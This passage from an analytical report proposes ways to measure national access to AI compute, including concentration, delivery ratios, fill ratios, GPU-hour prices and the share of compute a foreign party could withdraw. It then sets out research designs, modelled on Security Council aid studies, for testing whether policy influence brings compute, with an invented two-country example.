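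| National capacity | H100-equivalents that a country hosts, that its companies own, or that its companies sold as chip vendors ÷ world total | Customs records, owner estimates, national registers | Twice a year |
| Delivery ratio | Capacity now operating ÷ capacity announced *n* years ago, for the same projects | Announcements, grid records, satellite images | Yearly |
| Fill ratio and waiting time | GPU time granted ÷ GPU time requested; median days from application to first use | Bodies that allocate public compute | Every round |
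| Local and public-interest shares | GPU-hours that domestic users, or public-interest users, receive ÷ all operating GPU-hours | Operators' reports | Yearly |
| Research purchasing power | Annual compute budget ÷ price of a GPU-hour | Price indexes, grant records, surveys | Quarterly for prices, yearly for budgets |
| Withdrawable share | GPU-hours that a foreign party can stop within *n* days ÷ all GPU-hours used | Contracts, licences, switch-off drills | Yearly, and after any new export rule |

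### Concentration and national shares

By owner, Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give a five-firm share of 71% and an HHI of about 1,250. Concentration by user seems to be much lower. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, the middle estimates in Epoch AI's documentation of chip users give the five leading developers shares of roughly 10.9, 9.9, 7.4, 6.2 and 3.8%:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

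The other 62% of running compute would add to this, but nobody knows how it is divided among users. The result also depends on what counts as one user. Meta's AI laboratory and its advertising and recommendation systems probably each use about a million H100-equivalents. Counting them as one user raises Meta's contribution from about 39 points to 155.

If the HHI measured by user rose while the HHI measured by owner stayed the same, a few developers would be taking over more of the compute that others own, and smaller tenants would probably notice first. The HHI by owner can fall without any change in control, because a company can move its chips into a leasing firm that investors own on paper and still decide who may use them. Analysts should therefore assign chips to whoever has the right to sell or reassign them. Small changes in the index mean little, because corrections to the data can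 be just as large. Analysts should also recalculate older figures after every correction.

National capacity can be measured by the country that hosts the chips, the owner's country or the vendor's country. The same chip counts towards all three totals, so adding the shares together would count it three times. If a country's share rises only when measured by host, foreign companies probably own the additional chips.

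The OECD now measures hosting by automatically querying cloud providers' systems. It places each availability zone (a subdivision of a cloud region) in one of four tiers according to its best chip. The top tier includes both Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and the far newer B300. One published indicator is the share of a country's zones in each tier, so a country with a single zone and a handful of H100s would score 100% for the top tier. A provider could therefore greatly improve a small country's result at little cost. The method still doesn't count chips, and for now it leaves out Oracle. Customs records are a better guide to quantity, except where chips are smuggled.

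### From announcements to GPU time

A delivery ratio needs a starting date. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 100,128 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. Less than 5% of the total was deployed, but many of the projects were recent and not yet due, so the rest can't all be counted as failures.

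Suppose a country announces 100 MW in 2024 and 900 MW in 2026. In 2027, 80 MW of the 2024 batch is running and none of the 2026 batch is. The delivery ratio is 8% for all the announcements combined, but 80% for the 2024 batch after three years. A boom in announcements lowers the combined ratio even if builders are just as reliable as before, so the ratio should be calculated separately for each announcement year.

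Published project lists may also be unrepresentative. The deployed chips in Air Street Press's tracker total less than a million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The tracker gives exact figures for national machines where governments publish them, but estimates for private fleets.

A government could improve its delivery ratio by renaming a failed project or by cutting the target just before the deadline. To prevent this, the denominator should use the first published figure and include every cancelled project. Capacity should be measured in megawatts or chips rather than money. Richardson and colleagues point out that bulk discounts and local construction costs affect how much compute an investment buys.

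Canada's fill ratio rose much less than its capacity because researchers asked for more, so the ratio should be read alongside other figures, such as waiting time. Waiting time is easy to understate. If a programme has one deadline a year, a researcher whose need arises on a random day waits six months on average before applying, and a measure that starts at the application misses this. A programme can also shorten its recorded wait by rejecting people, unless unsuccessful applicants are still counted as waiting. If the fill ratio rises and the wait gets shorter while the number of applicants holds steady, access has probably improved.

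The local share shows how much of a data centre's work is for the country that hosts it. Few operators publish this figure. A government could require them to report it as a condition of a subsidy or a grid connection, as Norway already does with basic details. "Domestic" should refer to the organisation that decides what runs on the chips. Otherwise, a foreign company could qualify by renting through a local subsidiary. Public-interest users would include universities, hospitals and public bodies. Time should count only if users can book it in advance, so that an operator can't raise its local share by offering researchers the hours that nobody else wants.

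The public-interest share can rise without widening access. The World Bank warns that subsidised programmes may favour prestigious universities and well-established start-ups that already have some compute. Publishing the number of users and the share going to the ten largest would show whether this was happening.

### Prices and cut-offs

A GPU-hour can become cheaper for the industry and less affordable for a laboratory if research budgets fall faster. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year fell from around $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s in 2024. By mid-October 2026 an index of actual deals stood at $2.74. These prices come from different kinds of contract, so the comparison is rough:

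| Price of an H100-hour | Hours that $100,000 buys | H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 33,300 | 3.8 |
| $2.20 | 45,500 | 5.2 |
| $2.74 | 36,500 | 4.2 |

The choice of budget matters more than the price. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, so the median researcher could buy no hours at any price. Reporting the share of researchers who have a budget, and then the median among them, would be better. Prices can also be misleading if a provider advertises a cheap chip that is never available. Availability could be checked by asking several providers for 64 GPUs and recording how many could supply them within a month. The series should include a current model as well as the H100, because laboratories eventually need newer chips.

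The withdrawable share measures how much of a country's computing a foreign company or government could stop, and how quickly. Suppose a ministry uses 1,000 GPUs and rents 600 of them from an American cloud company. The contract may require six months' notice, but an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could override it within hours, so 60% of the ministry's computing would count as withdrawable within a day. The 400 GPUs in its own building would become withdrawable only over several years, as they wore out and needed foreign replacements.

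Suppliers and ministries both have reasons to report a low withdrawable share, and a "sovereign" label or a local subsidiary can make a low figure look plausible. The best evidence is a drill in which the ministry disconnects the supplier for a few days and records what still works. Tran found no direct measure of alternatives to a supplier in national datasets and suggests looking at tested migrations and whether services continued. The withdrawable share would also fall if a country stopped renting compute, so the total hours should be published with it.

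### Scoring seats and standing

To test whether influence brings compute, researchers need a score for influence that doesn't just reward turning up. For a policy seat, they could give one point for each of these facts:

- The body can decide something that companies or funders must follow, or it controls money or compute.
- The member can vote, veto or set the agenda.
- A published decision or programme includes something that the member proposed.

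A country would score zero for attending five conferences and signing five declarations. Kenya would earn a point for the ten test tasks it wrote for an exercise of the AI safety institutes, because the exercise used them. Two people should score each seat independently, without knowing how much compute the country has, and then compare results.

Political scientists have a more formal measure of voting power, the Shapley-Shubik index. If members join a proposal one at a time, a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its support turns a losing proposal into a winning one. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) cites a calculation for the UN Security Council. Each of the five permanent members, who can veto a resolution, has 19.6% of the power, while each of the ten rotating members has less than 0.2%. A rotating member is decisive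 only if all five permanent members and exactly three other rotating members have already joined.

A seat with little formal power may still be worth something to a government that wants its holder's vote. Kuziemko and Werker found that US aid to a developing country rose by 59% when it joined the UN Security Council as a rotating member. So the points should describe the seat without assuming what it is worth. Researchers should test seats on advisory panels, rule-making bodies and funding bodies separately, in case only one type brings compute.

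Research standing is easier to score, but the most convenient figures are poor measures of it. According to Tran's World Bank data, the number of scientific articles of all kinds per million people fell from 1,349 to 1,279 in the United States between 2013 and 2023, and rose from 258 to 661 in China. By this measure, American science declined during the years when American companies built the leading AI models. Better measures are citations compared with the average for the same field and year, peer-reviewed prizes, and the number of leading researchers who work at an institute at least half-time.

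Measures of research standing should exclude achievements that depended on access to compute. If a paper needed 10,000 of a company's GPUs, its authors already had access, so counting it would make standing appear to bring compute when the compute came first. Awards of GPU time should be excluded for the same reason.

### A test of conversion

Kuziemko and Werker's study is a good model because foreign aid raises many of the same difficulties as compute. They used records of American aid from 1946 to 2001 and considered three reasons why members of the Security Council might get more of it. Members might be selling their votes, the seat might draw attention to a country's needs, or the country might be becoming more important in the world, which would bring it both the seat and the aid.

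The timing helped to separate these explanations. Aid rose sharply in the year a country was elected to the council, stayed high during its two-year term, and then fell back almost immediately. A gradual rise in importance wouldn't produce such a sudden jump, and donors wouldn't forget a country's needs as soon as it left the council. Members cannot serve two terms in a row, so their departure doesn't depend on how well they are doing. The increase was also larger in years of major diplomatic events, when votes mattered more. UN aid rose by 8%, and most of the effect seems to have come from UNICEF, an agency over which the United States has long had great control.

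A similar test for compute would compare countries that gained influence with similar countries that didn't:

conversion effect = (growth in usable compute with the gain ÷ growth without it) − 1

If a country's usable compute grew from 1,000 to 6,000 H100-equivalents after it gained a seat, while similar countries went from 1,000 to 4,000, the effect would be 6 ÷ 4 − 1, or 50%. Growth is a better measure than the number of chips added, because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing so fast that any country with a large share will add many chips. Countries that start with none have no growth rate, so researchers would have to compare their chips per million people instead.

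The comparison countries should resemble the country that gained influence in income, electricity supply, access to capital and alliances. The World Bank adds local demand, internet connections and technical skills to the conditions that make a data centre viable. Alliances are the hardest to measure, but US export rules and defence treaties give some idea of which countries Washington trusts. Researchers should use data from before the gain in influence. If a summit led investors to build a power station that then attracted a data centre, treating the new electricity as a separate cause would hide part of the summit's effect.

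Compute may also lead to influence. Uzonyi argues that foreign aid helps a state win election to the Security Council, and forums on AI may likewise invite countries because they already have chips. If future members were already adding compute faster than similar countries before they joined, membership can't explain all of the difference. A better test would compare winners with countries that narrowly lost, for example in bids to host a summit. The presidency of the Council of the EU also avoids this problem, because it rotates in an order set years ahead and a country can't get it early by building data centres.

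Comparing institutes that narrowly won a major award with those that narrowly missed it would help show whether research standing brings access to compute. Their scientists should be about equally good, so if the winners later get more GPU time, the award's prestige is probably the reason, provided the award didn't include compute.

The small number of countries makes it hard to tell whether policy influence brings access to compute. If a seat raised a country's chance of getting a data centre from 20% to 30%, a simple study would need about 290 countries with a seat and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The world has fewer than 200 countries, and by late 2026 only four had hosted the main series of AI summits. Following each country over many years helps, but ten years of data on one country provide less information than data on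 ten countries. The question about research standing is much more likely to get a clear answer because there are far more institutes and individual researchers. Canada's 2025 competition for computing time, for example, had 702 applications.

Researchers also have to choose how long after a gain in influence or standing to look for a change in access. Governments can change aid within months, but large data centres take years to build. A one-year lag is reasonable for cloud credits and export licences, while data centres need three to five years. With a much longer lag, other causes, such as a change of government, could affect the result, and many of the first chips would be obsolete. Researchers should fix the lags before they see the results. If they tried ten lags in independent tests at the 5% level, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect where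 none existed (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The sudden fall that Kuziemko and Werker observed would also be hard to reproduce with data centres, because they stay in place after a country leaves its seat. But licences, credits and new contracts can stop quickly, so they are the best place to look for a similar pattern. The source of the compute is another clue, because if a government gave a country compute in return for its vote, most of the extra chips should come from that government's own programmes or companies.

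### Two invented countries

All the numbers in this example are made up. Country A is a member of six AI bodies and announced a huge building programme in 2024, while Country B is a member of one and announced a modest programme. One megawatt runs 700 H100s, and local users in both countries have three-year contracts.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI bodies with a seat | 6 | 1 |
| Capacity announced in 2024 | 500 MW | 60 MW |
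| Capacity operating in 2027 | 25 MW | 48 MW |
| Delivery ratio after three years | 5% | 80% |
| H100s operating | 17,500 | 33,600 |
| Local users' share | 4% | 25% |
| H100s for local users | 700 | 8,400 |
| H100s that local users requested | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fill ratio | 70% | 42% |
| Share that a foreign party can stop within 30 days | 90% | 40% |
| H100s for local users beyond such a cut-off | 70 | 5,040 |

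An index based on seats and announcements would put Country A far ahead. Its fill ratio is also better, but only because local researchers expect little and so ask for little. Country B's users have 12 times as many chips as Country A's, and would have 72 times as many after a cut-off.

The table can't show whether Country A's seats were useful. Country A's local users had 200 H100s in 2024, before it gained the seats, and 700 in 2027, a 3.5-fold increase. If usable compute in six similar countries without new seats grew 2.5-fold on average, Country A would have had about 500 H100s without its seats. The estimated conversion effect is then 200 extra chips, or 40% (3.5 ÷ 2.5 − 1). Country B gained no seat, so its much larger stock of chips isn't evidence about conversion.

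The 40% might still be due to chance. If growth in the six similar countries ranged from 1.8-fold to 4.1-fold, Country A's result would be unremarkable. If an ally had relaxed its export rules for Country A in the same year, that could also explain the result. A minister in Country A could fairly say the seats may have helped a little. But the minister would probably get more chips for local users by raising their share of the 17,500 already running from 4% to 10%.

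### Results that would count against each view

The view that owners of compute set the rules implies that governments with little compute rarely change what owners do. It would be weakened if such governments repeatedly got companies to alter their products or open them to inspection, and succeeded about as often as governments with similar-sized markets and much more compute. One success by the EU wouldn't be enough, because its market is so unusual. Any count of these cases should include failed attempts, because counting only successes would overstate governments' influence.

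The claim that countries can use a seat in policy forums to gain compute would be doubtful if a large study found no such effect after one, three or five years. The study would have to be precise enough to rule out a useful gain, perhaps 10% more usable compute. An imprecise result from four summit hosts wouldn't settle the question. Adams's argument about minerals and electricity concerns contract terms, so it needs a different test. It would be weaker if countries with scarce minerals or spare power got no larger share of GPU time for their own users, and no better prices, than countries without them.

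After a real cut-off, researchers could compare governments that had a second supplier and a tested reserve with governments that had neither. If both groups lost essential services about equally often, the preparation would have made little difference, and the case for secure access would be weaker. Laboratories also can't rely on compute they can't afford, so the case would be weaker if GPU prices rose faster than public budgets for several years.

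If having few owners makes AI easier to govern, regulators should learn about more of the largest training runs before release as fewer owners control those runs. If regulators instead learn about fewer of them, that would suggest the owners had become better at resisting regulators. Serious harm from models running on small clusters would also count against this view, because a regulator that watched only the largest owners would have missed those models.
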